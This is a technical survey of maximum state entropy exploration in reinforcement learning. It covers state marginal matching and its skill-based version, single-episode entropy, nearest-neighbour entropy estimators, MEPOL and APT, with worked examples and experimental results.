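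If the agent will later have to find a goal drawn from a known distribution, the best target distribution is roughly proportional to the square root of the goal distribution. Suppose the goal is in one place with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2. An agent that goes to the first place in two thirds of its episodes and the second in the rest needs 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 episodes on average to find it. Visiting the places in proportion to the goal probabilities takes 2 episodes, as does visiting them equally often.

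The true ρ is unknown, so SMM trains a density model q(s) to approximate it. Replacing ρ with q in the reward changes the entropy term into

E[−log q(s)] = H(S) + KL(ρ ‖ q).

The divergence is never negative, so this expression is lowest, and equal to H(S), when q matches ρ. The original problem therefore becomes a max-min game:

max over π, min over q, of E[log p*(s) − log q(s)].

Training the density model makes the visited states more probable under q, while training the policy moves the agent to states that q considers improbable. If each side only responds to the other's latest move, they can chase each other in circles, as in the example with the left and right states. SMM instead uses fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves:

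1. Fit a new density model to the states in the replay buffer, which come from all the policies so far.
2. Train the policy on the reward log p*(s) − log q̄(s), where q̄ is the average of the density models so far.
3. Add the new policy's transitions to the buffer and repeat.
4. At the end, return all the past policies. The agent picks one of them at random at the start of each episode.

The average over past policies approaches the solution of the game. The last policy would be the wrong one to keep, because it is only a best response to one fixed reward and may be as narrow as "always right".

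In practice, Lee and colleagues used only the latest density model in step 2, which makes SMM almost the same as the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues. The latest model is fitted to the states visited by all past policies, so −log q is, up to a constant, the entropy gradient at the average of their state distributions. Sampling evenly from policies across all of training worked less well, possibly because the early policies were poor, so they sampled from ten past policies and favoured recent ones.

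### From a gridworld to a robot hand

The first SMM experiment used a grid with two hallways that cross. The state at the crossing was a "noisy TV", meaning its outcomes were unusually random. The grid was small enough to compute every model exactly. SMM visited all the states evenly, while methods that reward prediction errors or rare visits spent too much time at the noisy state. Without averaging over past policies, SMM alternated between the left and right halves of the grid.

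The larger simulated task was Fetch, a robot arm with a block on a table. The target distribution spread the block evenly over the table and favoured small movements and keeping the gripper near the block. After a million steps, SMM's state entropy was at least as high as that of soft actor-critic, two count-based methods, the curiosity method ICM and an imitation method. The researchers admit that this comparison favours SMM, since SMM maximises state entropy.

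A better test is whether the learned policy helps with a later task. The researchers chose a goal position for the block, hid it from the agent and counted the episodes until the block reached it. SMM's success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and it needed only a quarter as many episodes as ICM to reach the same performance. Most of this advantage seems to come from averaging over past policies, because SMM without it did about as well as ICM. The averaging also raised the state entropy of the other exploration methods.

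The real robot was D'Claw, a three-fingered hand that turns a knob. The researchers trained five policies per method in simulation and ran each for 100 episodes on the hardware. SMM turned the knob more than soft actor-critic did, and further in both directions. The differences were statistically significant, though only just for the total number of rotations (one-sided p = 0.046). In a second experiment, the agents learned directly on the hardware for 100,000 steps (about nine hours), and SMM again covered a wider range of angles.

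These experiments are not strictly reward-free, because the target distribution contains information about what matters, such as staying close to the block. The competing exploration methods received the same information as a reward. In a separate navigation test, the target put all its probability on the far ends of several long hallways. SMM fully explored about 60% of the hallways, while soft actor-critic rarely explored more than 20%. These results are good evidence that SMM explores well when given a sensible target, but weaker evidence for maximising plain state entropy when nobody knows which features of the state will matter.

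### The mixture version and its four-term reward

SMM also has a version with skills, which Lee and colleagues call SM4. The agent has to match the target with p(s), the average of the skills' visitation distributions p(s|z). Bayes' rule gives

p(s) = p(s|z) p(z) / p(z|s).

Substituting this into the reward log p*(s) − log p(s) splits it into four terms:

r(s,z) = log p*(s) − log p(s|z) + log p(z|s) − log p(z).

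The first term rewards states that the target makes probable, and the second rewards states that this skill rarely visits. The third is DIAYN's reward for being recognisable. The fourth rewards skills that the algorithm seldom draws, so it makes no difference when all skills are equally likely.

With a uniform target, the first term is constant. Averaging the second over skills and states gives H(S|Z), and averaging the last two gives I(S;Z). The objective is therefore

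H(S) = H(S|Z) + I(S;Z).

This is the state-entropy form of mutual information with H(S|Z) moved to the other side. SM4 therefore rewards each skill for spreading out across states, which the mutual-information objective penalises.

The four-state example shows the difference. In case A, each of two skills stays in one state, and in case B, each covers two states of its own. The last column adds a case in which both skills cover all four states evenly.

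| | Case A | Case B | Both skills cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(S∣Z) | 0 | log 2 | log 4 |
| I(S;Z) | log 2 | log 2 | 0 |
| Sum, H(S) | log 2 | log 4 | log 4 |

Unlike mutual information, SM4's objective is higher in case B than in case A, and it is the same in case B as in the last case, where the two skills are identical. Although SM4's reward includes a discriminator, the exact objective does not favor different skills over identical ones that together cover the space equally well. Different skills are useful mainly because several narrow policies may be easier to learn than one broad one.

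If H(S|Z) has weight w, the objective becomes H(S) + (w − 1)H(S|Z), so a weight below 1 favours distinct skills and a weight above 1 favours skills that each cover the whole state space. Lee and colleagues tuned the terms' weights and kept them at 1 for Fetch and the navigation test.

SM4 learns a density model for each skill and a discriminator for p(z|s). Errors in the density models raise the estimate of H(S|Z), while errors in the discriminator lower the estimate of I(S;Z). The sum of the two estimates therefore approximates H(S) but isn't an upper or lower bound on it.

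On Fetch, increasing the number of skills from one to two to four helped the agent find hidden goals sooner with the same total amount of training. The gain was smaller when the agent also averaged over past policies, so the benefits of the two techniques partly overlap.

### Did earlier methods almost match the distribution?

Lee and colleagues say that earlier mutual-information methods, including DIAYN, "almost" perform distribution matching. They argue that DIAYN's reward contains the last two of the four terms and lacks only −log p(s|z). Eysenbach, the first author of DIAYN, was also a joint first author of the SMM paper.

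The shortfall depends on the number of skills. Suppose that K skills each stay in a different one of n states, which maximises the mutual information. The divergence from a uniform target is then log(n/K). It is zero if there are as many skills as states, but for four skills on a 10 × 10 grid it is log 25 = 3.22 nats. The divergence for an agent that never moves is log 100 = 4.61 nats, so the four skills reduce it by less than a third.

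DIAYN's action-entropy term discourages staying put, which partly makes up for the missing state-entropy term. But when Lee and colleagues removed parts of SM4's reward in the navigation test, performance depended most on the state-entropy term, which suggests that it is important. They also suggest that its absence may explain why the earlier methods failed to scale. "Almost" therefore describes the formula fairly, but not the behaviour it produces when there are few skills.

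"Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching" makes a similar claim about methods that reward prediction errors, with better evidence. SMM's density model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and reconstructs it, so −log q(s) amounts to a squared reconstruction error. Prediction-error methods do not settle on a policy that explores, because their reward fades as predictions improve, but they may still visit most states over the course of training. This fits the finding that averaging their past policies increases coverage. The analogy fails for a noisy TV, whose random images keep the prediction error high however often the agent visits.

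### One episode or many

Both algorithms return a mixture of policies. Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that a single policy has the same visitation distribution as the mixture if, in each state, it takes each action as often as the mixture does on average. In the three-state example, that policy flips a coin. It needs no memory, and no policy with memory can achieve a higher H(S).

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, point out that this result concerns visits averaged over infinitely many episodes. They instead measure the entropy of the visits within each episode, then average it across episodes. This average is never higher than the entropy of the averaged visits, and it can be much lower. The table compares four policies in the three-state example, with episodes of four steps.

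| Policy | Entropy of the average visits | Average entropy of one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Choose left or right once per episode | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Flip a coin each time | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Alternate between left and right | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The second policy is the kind of mixture that SMM and the method of Hazan and colleagues produce. Averaged over episodes, its state visits are as even as possible, but no single episode is more varied than under "always left". Only the alternating policy does well on both measures, and it has to remember which way it went last. Knowing the time step would also be enough in this example, but not in general when the environment is random.

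Mutti and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy with access to the full history can always achieve the best result for a single episode. A memoryless policy does worse wherever its best option is to randomise. In tests on two three-state environments, with episodes of nine and ten steps, the best memoryless policy produced lower state entropy than the best policy with memory. But finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They suggest compromises such as remembering only the last few states, using a recurrent network, or searching ahead from the current state.

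Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) tried the last of these in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*. They show that, with discounting, the agent can replace the full history with its current state and a running count of how often it has taken each action in each state. Before each move, a tree search runs 4,000 iterations to simulate possible futures. The table gives their single-episode score, where lower values mean higher entropy.

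| Environment | Random actions | Best policy for average visits | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The policy that is optimal for average visits does barely better than random actions in a single episode. In the environment of Viteri and colleagues, the optimal agent stays in one random state, so its entropy within a long episode would be close to zero. The tree search does better, but it needs a simulator and a count for every state and action, which is impractical in large environments.

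The right measure depends on how the agent will use the policy. Average visits may be enough if the agent can collect data over many episodes before fine-tuning, but not if it has only one attempt to find something.

### Later work on the original problem

Recent work has also looked for faster ways to maximise the entropy of average visits. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoid running each new policy to measure its visits. Their method, EVE, repeatedly updates a value for each state-action pair. The value rises if the action leads to other valuable states, and also if few routes lead to the state in question. They prove that the updates converge and that further rounds then steadily increase the entropy. The method needs a full table of the environment's transitions, which it assumes are deterministic, and it spreads visits over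 state-action pairs rather than states alone. So far they have tested it only in gridworlds.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends the theory beyond small tables of states by assuming that a known set of features describes how the environment responds to actions. One version of its algorithm collects fresh data for every policy and needs a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the target error. A second version reuses old data and reduces this growth to 1/ε², but has an extra error that depends on the type of policy. The corresponding bound of Hazan and colleagues for a smooth objective grows as 1/ε³. These rates hold for entropy with a fixed amount of smoothing, and the guarantee is still for a mixture of all the policies from training.

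Reusing old data is difficult because an algorithm that computes −log ρ(s) from the replay buffer measures the entropy of the buffer, not that of the current policy. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) corrects for this by returning to the convex problem over visitation distributions. For each stored transition, it calculates the ratio of how often the best policy would make that transition to how often it occurs in the data. It then trains a single policy to favour transitions with high ratios. A penalty keeps the solution close to the data.

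The SEMDICE paper compares its method with simpler ones in 100 random environments, each with 20 states and four actions. SEMDICE's policy reached the maximum state entropy. A method that computed its reward from the buffer filled the buffer with data spread almost perfectly evenly across the states, but its policy did not reach the maximum. Training only on fresh data from the current policy came close to the maximum, but took about 100 times as many samples. On a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, SEMDICE's policies were a better starting point for fine-tuning than those of other state-entropy methods, but CIC did better than SEMDICE.

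SEMDICE's practical version is exact only in deterministic environments and has no convergence proof yet. In continuous spaces, it also requires an estimate of how densely the stored data cover each state, which is hard to estimate when states have many dimensions.

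## 1987 to 2020: estimating entropy from distances between samples

Hazan et al. and Lee et al. reward an agent with −log ρ(s), so their methods need a model of how densely the agent's visits cover the state space. Such a model is practical when a few numbers describe the state, but not when the state is a camera image. In 1987, Kozachenko and Leonenko had estimated entropy without a density model, using the distance between each sample and its nearest neighbour. Reinforcement learning researchers often call this a particle estimator, and the MEPOL algorithm applied it to policy search in 2020.

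### Why density models struggled

The simplest density model is a histogram, which divides the space into cells and counts the visits to each. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Even with only two bins per number there are 2¹²²⁸⁸ cells, so nearly every image falls into its own cell and the counts are useless. Kernel density estimators instead place a small bump of probability on every sample, but Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, warn that both kinds of model easily become unstable in high dimensions. A neural network can model images, but it has to account for every pixel, so it may give a familiar place a low probability because of an unusual texture. The agent then gets a reward for finding unusual textures.

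Density estimation is difficult even when states are much simpler than images. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, ran the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues on simulated robots. They could not get reliable density estimates from 500-step episodes, so they used much longer ones, with 100,000 states per estimate for the ant and a million for a humanoid. Their own method, MEPOL, used 10,000 states per update on the same robots.

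### From a ball to an entropy

Suppose we have N samples x₁, …, x_N from an unknown density p(x) in d dimensions. Let Rᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other samples. A ball of radius Rᵢ around xᵢ has volume

Vᵢ = c_d Rᵢᵈ,

where c_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. On a line c₁ = 2, in a plane c₂ = π, and in space c₃ = 4π/3.

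The ball reaches k of the other N − 1 samples, so it should hold about k/(N − 1) of the probability, or roughly k/N. If the density hardly changes inside the ball, that probability is also about p(xᵢ)Vᵢ. Setting the two equal gives a local density estimate:

p(xᵢ) ≈ k / ((N − 1) c_d Rᵢᵈ).

Entropy is the average of −log p(x), so we take the negative logarithm of this estimate at every sample and average:

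H ≈ log(N − 1) − log k + log c_d + (d/N) Σ log Rᵢ.

This first version has a systematic error because the probability inside the ball is random. Devroye and Györfi (2021), in *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate*, use the fact that for k = 1 this probability behaves like the smallest of N − 1 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the density. With five samples, the logarithm of the smallest of four such numbers averages −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = −2.08, whereas log(1/4) is −1.39.

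In general, the average logarithm is ψ(k) − ψ(N). Here ψ is the digamma function, which for a whole number n is

ψ(n) = −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

It approaches log n as n grows, so the correction matters mainly for small numbers. The gap between log k and ψ(k) is 0.58 nats for k = 1, 0.13 for k = 4 and 0.05 for k = 10. Putting the correct average in place of log(k/(N − 1)) gives the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator:

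**H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log c_d + (d/N) Σ log Rᵢ.**

Some papers write log(N − 1) or log N instead of ψ(N), which makes almost no difference in a large sample.

The 1987 version used only the nearest neighbour. In *Nearest neighbor estimates of entropy* (2003), Singh, Misra and colleagues extended it to the k-th neighbour. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan say in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) that the 2003 argument for consistency was heuristic and that full proofs came later. A small k keeps the balls small, so the density varies less inside them, while a large k averages out more of the randomness. Çadırcı and Singull give 3, 5 and 10 as typical choices.

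The average entropy estimate is much more reliable than the density estimates at individual samples. With k = 1, the density estimate at a single sample does not converge to the true density, however large N becomes. Even where the true density is uniform, the estimated −log p at one sample has a standard deviation of about 1.28 nats, which falls to about 0.53 with k = 4. These errors largely cancel over thousands of samples, but an algorithm that rewards individual transitions by their neighbour distance includes the noise in each reward.

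### Five points on a line

Take the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, with k = 1. The constants are ψ(5) − ψ(1) = 2.08 and log 2 = 0.69. The nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, and since log 1 = 0, only the last distance adds anything:

H ≈ 2.08 + 0.69 + (log 7)/5 = 3.17 nats.

The isolated point contributes most, with a term of 4.72 nats in the average compared with 2.78 for each of the others. Moving it from 10 to 20 would raise its term by 0.89 nats and the estimate by 0.18. An agent that maximises the estimate therefore gains by visiting states far from its other visits, but the gain grows only logarithmically with distance.

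If we spread the five points evenly over the same interval, every distance becomes 2.5 and the estimate rises.

| Points | Nearest-neighbour distances | Average log distance | Estimate, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 0.39 | 3.17 |
| 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 2.5 each | 0.92 | 3.69 |

The ranking is sensible, but both values are impossible for a distribution on this interval. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy there, log 10 = 2.30 nats.

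Part of the excess comes from balls that extend past the ends of the interval. In the first sample, the ball around 10 runs from 3 to 17, although no point can lie beyond 10. Cutting the balls off there and at the other end lowers both estimates by 0.28 nats.

The rest is due to the tiny sample, which need not look like a typical random draw. Five random points usually include a close pair, and the digamma correction accounts for this. The estimate averages 2.38 nats over many random draws of five points from the uniform distribution, only 0.08 too high. Neither sample in the table contains a pair closer than 1, so the formula gives both an estimate typical of a wider distribution.

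If the points are evenly spaced, the entropy estimate remains log 2 + 0.58 = 1.27 nats above the true value even on a very fine grid. An agent that crosses a track once at constant speed produces such a grid.

### When the estimate converges

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of samples grows. The usual proofs assume independent samples from a distribution with a density, and some regularity conditions. For k = 1, Devroye and Györfi show that the density need not be smooth. If the entropy is finite, the average error goes to zero exactly when the average of log(‖x‖ + 1) is finite, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin.

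Their counterexample spreads a uniform density over ever shorter intervals that start at 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The intervals have a total length of 1, so the true entropy is 0, but the estimate grows without limit because the gaps between the intervals are so large. This problem is unlikely to arise with a simulated robot, whose states usually stay within a bounded region.

The other two assumptions are more of a problem in reinforcement learning. If an agent gets stuck and records exactly the same state more than k times, Rᵢ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The estimate also fails when the states lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the number of coordinates used to describe them. For example, a unit quaternion describes a robot's orientation with four coordinates, but the possible orientations fill only three dimensions. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances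 with Application to Entropy Estimation* (Singh and Póczos, 2016) therefore states its results in terms of the data's intrinsic dimension. If the formula uses the number of coordinates instead, the estimate falls towards minus infinity as samples accumulate, although it can still rank policies at a fixed sample size.

Successive states of an agent are also far from independent. In *Consistent Entropy Estimation for Stationary Time Series*, Young and Dunson (2019) prove that the bias still vanishes if the process has the same distribution at every step and the dependence between states decays fast enough over time. The rate they guarantee is no better than about N^(−1/(d+1)), which is slower than for independent samples.

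Gao, Hou and Lin (2026), in *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, show that if dependence between samples fades exponentially, the distance to the k-th neighbour scales as (k/N)^(1/s), as it does for independent samples, where s is the local intrinsic dimension. The proof assumes that k grows at least in proportion to log N. These results make the estimator more credible for long runs of one policy, but they do not cover episodes that keep restarting from the same place or a replay buffer that mixes many policies.

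### Many dimensions and hard edges

Even with ideal samples, the estimate deteriorates as the dimension grows. The ball around each sample holds a roughly fixed share of the probability, so Rᵢᵈ × p(xᵢ) stays about constant and Rᵢ is roughly proportional to p(xᵢ)^(−1/d). A tenfold lower density makes the neighbour distance ten times as long on a line, but only 17% longer in 15 dimensions (10^(1/15) ≈ 1.17).

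Random variation in the distances shrinks in the same proportion as the difference, so the shrinking alone does not hide the difference in noise. But the formula multiplies log Rᵢ by d, so a systematic error of 17% in the distances shifts a 15-dimensional estimate by 2.3 nats, as much as a tenfold error in the density would.

The estimator's bias comes mainly from assuming that the density is uniform inside the ball. For smooth densities with sufficiently light tails in d ≥ 3 dimensions, Berrett and colleagues find a leading bias of order (k/N)^(2/d). The table shows the consequences for several values of d. MEPOL's experiments used 7, 24 and 200 dimensions, among others.

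| Dimensions | Longer distance at a tenth of the density | Samples needed to halve the leading bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115% | 2.8 times as many |
| 7 | 39% | 11 times |
| 15 | 17% | 181 times |
| 24 | 10% | 4,096 times |
| 200 | 1.2% | about 10³⁰ times |

The variance is less of a concern, since Singh and Póczos prove that it falls as 1/N under their conditions. Berrett and colleagues show that in up to three dimensions, the estimator is typically as accurate in large samples as averaging the true −log p. In four or more dimensions, the bias usually prevents this. They restore the accuracy by taking a weighted average of the estimates for several values of k, with weights that cancel the leading bias terms, but the density must be smoother as the dimension rises.

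Edges also cause larger errors in many dimensions. Suppose 10,000 samples fill a 15-dimensional cube evenly and k = 4. A ball with 4/10,000 of the cube's volume has a radius of 0.63 times the cube's side. Wherever its centre is, part of the ball lies outside the cube, where there are no samples, so the neighbour distances are longer than this radius and the formula overestimates the entropy.

Ho, Park and Oh (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing*, describe this boundary bias as potentially severe. *Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (2023) cuts the neighbourhoods off at the edge, as in the five-point example, which removes the bias for uniform data. For other data, it first trains a neural network to map the samples to a nearly uniform distribution. This works better in high dimensions, but it again requires learning a density model.

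Lombardi and Pant (2015), in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, list two difficult cases: variables that nearly determine one another, and variables with very different variances. Robot states can have both problems, since joints move together and velocities vary far more than angles. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reducing the dimension before estimating entropy in many such cases, and says the bias can be positive or negative.

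The bias depends on the shape of the distribution, which the policy controls. An agent can therefore raise the estimate partly by moving towards distributions whose entropy the formula overestimates. A constant bias would not affect training, because it would leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

### MEPOL: improving a policy with the estimate

MEPOL, short for Maximum Entropy POLicy optimization, searches for a single policy that maximises the entropy of the states visited in an episode of T steps, averaged over episodes. It therefore does not need the mixtures of policies that the methods of Hazan et al. and Lee et al. return. It improves the entropy estimate directly, so it uses no intrinsic reward.

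The difficulty is that the formula contains only distances between recorded states. Changing the policy's parameters does not move those states, so the gradient is zero. MEPOL instead changes how much each state counts. If the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the actions that led to a state, that state gets a higher importance weight:

w̄ᵢ = Π π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where the product runs over all the steps of the trajectory up to state i. The environment's own transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. Dividing each w̄ᵢ by the sum of all of them gives normalised weights wᵢ.

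Let Wᵢ be the sum of the weights of the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ. It estimates the probability that the new policy gives to the ball, so Wᵢ/Vᵢ is the new density, and the entropy estimate becomes

H_new ≈ −Σ (Wᵢ/k) log(Wᵢ/Vᵢ) + log k − ψ(k).

If the policies are identical, every weight is 1/N and the formula reduces to the ordinary estimator, with log N in place of ψ(N). Otherwise it depends on the new policy through the weights, and its gradient is

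−Σ (∇Wᵢ/k) (1 + log(Wᵢ/Vᵢ)).

The paper has Vᵢ where there should be a 1, because of an error in differentiating the logarithm. Following the gradient makes actions that lead to sparse regions more likely.

Importance weights are reliable only while the two policies are similar. If the new policy makes every action in a 500-step trajectory 1% more likely, the last state's weight before normalisation is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. A few trajectories can therefore dominate the estimate. Mutti and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator's bias approaches zero as the number of samples grows, but its variance can be large when the policies differ a lot.

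MEPOL therefore restricts each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy in which the estimate should still hold. It measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new state distributions with the same neighbours, as the average of log((k/N)/Wᵢ). One round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record N states.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of every state and compute the volumes Vᵢ.
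3. Take gradient steps on the weighted estimate, recomputing the weights each time, until the divergence exceeds a threshold δ or the number of steps reaches a cap.
4. Discard the states and start again with the new policy.

For the ant and the humanoid, each round used 20 trajectories of 500 steps, with k = 4 and at most 30 gradient steps. The listed threshold for the main experiments is δ = 15 nats, which is so loose that the cap on gradient steps probably ended the updates in many rounds. Some additional experiments used δ = 0.05. With a tree-based index, the time for the neighbour search grows roughly as N log N instead of N².

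### What MEPOL learned

The researchers compared MEPOL with random actions and with MaxEnt, their name for the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues. Scoring the methods on the particle estimate would favour MEPOL, which maximises it, so they also divided two dimensions of the state into cells and computed the ordinary discrete entropy. For the ant and the humanoid, the two dimensions were the robot's horizontal position. The table gives averages over eight runs.

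| | Mountain car | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 5 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| MEPOL | 4.31 | 3.67 | 1.92 |
| MaxEnt | 3.36 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Random actions | 1.98 | 1.86 | 0.84 |

MEPOL leads by a wide margin on all three tasks, and MaxEnt barely beats random actions on the two robots. But the researchers ran MaxEnt by choosing a new policy from the mixture at every step, following the original code, rather than one per episode as its inventors intended. They report that choosing one per episode did worse. They also tried SMM, but could not get it to do significantly better than random actions. The results are good evidence for MEPOL over the available implementations, but weaker evidence against density models in general.

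Each of these tests measured entropy over only part of the robot's state. MEPOL maximised entropy over seven of the 29 numbers in the ant's state, which give its position and the orientation of its torso, and over 24 of the humanoid's 47. The researchers left out velocities partly because sudden spikes in velocity could distort the distances, a practical case of the unequal variances that Lombardi and Pant describe.

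To show that the method can handle more dimensions, they also ran it on a grid world with 200-dimensional states and actions, where the estimated entropy rose during training. With that many dimensions, a tenfold difference in density changes the distance between neighbours by about 1%, so the rise shows that the states spread out overall but is weak evidence of how evenly they spread.

The choice of T affects what the agent learns. In a smaller grid world with four rooms, a policy trained on 200-step episodes concentrated on places it could reach easily, and its entropy was low when it ran for longer. The humanoid had no obstacles around it, and policies trained on short episodes still explored well in longer ones.

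In the fine-tuning tests, the reward was 1 for reaching a goal and 0 everywhere else. The ant had three tasks, which were to turn over from its back, jump higher than three units, and travel more than seven units from its start. The humanoid had to stand up from the ground. The standard algorithm TRPO, starting from a MEPOL policy, did better on these tasks than TRPO, soft actor-critic, SMM, ICM and a count-based method, all trained from scratch. The pretrained ant could turn over before any fine-tuning.

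These tests show that pretraining can make sparse rewards much easier to find, but the comparison leaves out MEPOL's millions of pretraining steps. For the travelling and standing-up tasks, the researchers also pretrained on spatial position alone, which gave the agent prior information about which part of the state would matter. Policies pretrained on the larger sets of features still helped on these tasks, but learned more slowly.

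Estimating entropy without a density model still requires a sensible distance between states. Two images of the same place can differ in thousands of pixels, and Mutti and colleagues suggest that learning from images may require a learned representation in which distances are meaningful. They did not test MEPOL on images. MEPOL also needs a fresh batch of states for every update, because its importance weights compare only the current policy with the next one. APT, published the following year, dropped the weights and turned the neighbour distance into a reward for each stored transition.

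## 2020 to 2021: APT turns the estimate into a reward computed in minibatches

APT (Active Pre-Training) uses neighbour distances as its reward, so it can work with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Liu and Abbeel could therefore train agents on old data, and on camera images as well as joint angles. The tradeoff is that the reward is only loosely an estimate of entropy.

*State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits two groups with measuring neighbour distances between learned embeddings in 2020, before APT. One group's encoder learned the environment's dynamics, and the other's learned to infer the agent's actions. APT combined the idea with contrastive learning and a long phase without any task reward.

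### From an image to a reward

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of transitions from the replay buffer.
2. Make two altered copies of each image by shifting it a few pixels and changing its colours slightly. Train the encoder to place two copies of the same image closer together than copies of different images. This is contrastive learning.
3. Find the k nearest neighbours of each embedding among the others in the minibatch.
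4. Compute a reward from the distances to those neighbours.
5. Divide it by a running average of past rewards, to keep its scale steady.
6. Update the policy and its value function, which predicts the sum of future rewards, with DrQ, an existing algorithm for learning from images.

For an embedding z with d dimensions and neighbours z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾, the reward in step 4 is

r = log( c + (1/k) Σ ‖z − z⁽ʲ⁾‖ᵈ ),

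where c = 1. Raising a distance to the power d gives a number proportional to the volume of a ball with that radius, as in the particle estimator.

APT's reward depends on the embedding size, the number of neighbours, the minibatch size and the buffer size. Liu and Abbeel reduced DrQ's embedding from 50 numbers to 15, though their appendix lists an output size of 5. They tried 3, 5 and 10 neighbours. The appendix gives a minibatch of 512 and a buffer of 100,000, but its table for the Atari games lists a minibatch of 32 and unlimited memory.

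APT learns off-policy, meaning the current policy can learn from transitions that older policies collected. It recomputes the reward each time it samples a transition, so the same transition can receive a high reward in one minibatch and a low one in another.

### A thousand samples in place of a million

With N samples in d dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour is roughly proportional to (k/N)^(1/d). Cutting N from a million to a thousand therefore multiplies the distances by 1000^(1/15) ≈ 1.6 when d = 15.

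It would be harmless if every distance grew by exactly this factor. The sum of logarithms would rise by log 1000 = 6.9 nats for every policy, and the ψ(N) term in the full formula would cancel the increase. APT can omit this term because its minibatch size is fixed.

Estimating entropy from minibatches loses detail. With k = 10 and a minibatch of 512, the ball reaching a state's tenth-nearest neighbor in the minibatch holds about 2% of the buffer, or 2,000 of 100,000 transitions. A search of the whole buffer would use a ball containing only ten. The minibatch estimate therefore blurs any gap or cluster much smaller than its ball.

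The factor of 1.6 is large compared with the 17% change in distance that a tenfold difference in density makes. If samples fill a 15-dimensional cube evenly and we ignore the edges, the tenth neighbour is about 0.49 times the cube's side away among a million samples, and 0.78 times among a thousand. The nearest neighbours in a minibatch can therefore be most of the way across the space.

Random sampling also adds variance, since each draw brings different neighbours. Proto-RL, published the same year, criticised this variance and used learned cluster centres to choose the neighbours.

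### How the reward differs from entropy

APT takes the logarithm of the average volume out to the k nearest neighbours, whereas the estimator uses only the volume out to the k-th. If the density is constant around a state, averaging lowers the reward by about 0.6 nats for k = 10. This shift is the same everywhere, so it does not change which states the agent prefers. Under the same assumption, the averaged volume is about 13% noisier than the volume out to the tenth neighbour. Liu and Abbeel nevertheless found averaging more robust and stable, possibly because real densities are uneven and nearer neighbours reflect the density closer to the state.

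The constant c prevents the reward from falling to minus infinity when an image occurs many times, but it also changes what the agent maximises. If all the neighbours are half a unit away, the average in the formula is 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003. For such small values, log(1 + x) is close to x, so the reward is nearly proportional to the ball's volume instead of its logarithm. Increasing the distance from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the reward 15 times as large, and dividing by the running average does not change that ratio.

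A reward proportional to volume is roughly one over the density, 1/ρ(s). The average of 1/ρ(s) over an agent's visits is the size of the region it visits, however unevenly it spreads its time there. In crowded parts of the embedding space, APT therefore rewards something closer to coverage than to Shannon entropy. That need not be worse, since *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several kinds of entropy and reports that data collected by maximising a generalised "behavioural" entropy led to better policies than data from Shannon entropy on every task tested.

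As in SMM, the reward is highest where past policies seldom went. But SMM ends with a mixture of those policies, while APT fine-tunes only the last one. The SEMDICE experiments showed that the last policy can fall short of maximum entropy even when the states in the buffer are evenly spread. A buffer of 100,000 transitions also covers less than a tenth of a run of five million steps, so states the agent left long ago can become rewarding again.

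Sampling a minibatch at random reduces the dependence between samples. With 512 draws from 100,000 transitions, the chance that a state's immediate successor is also in the minibatch is about 0.5%. But the whole buffer may still contain only a few hundred episodes, and random sampling does not make them more varied.

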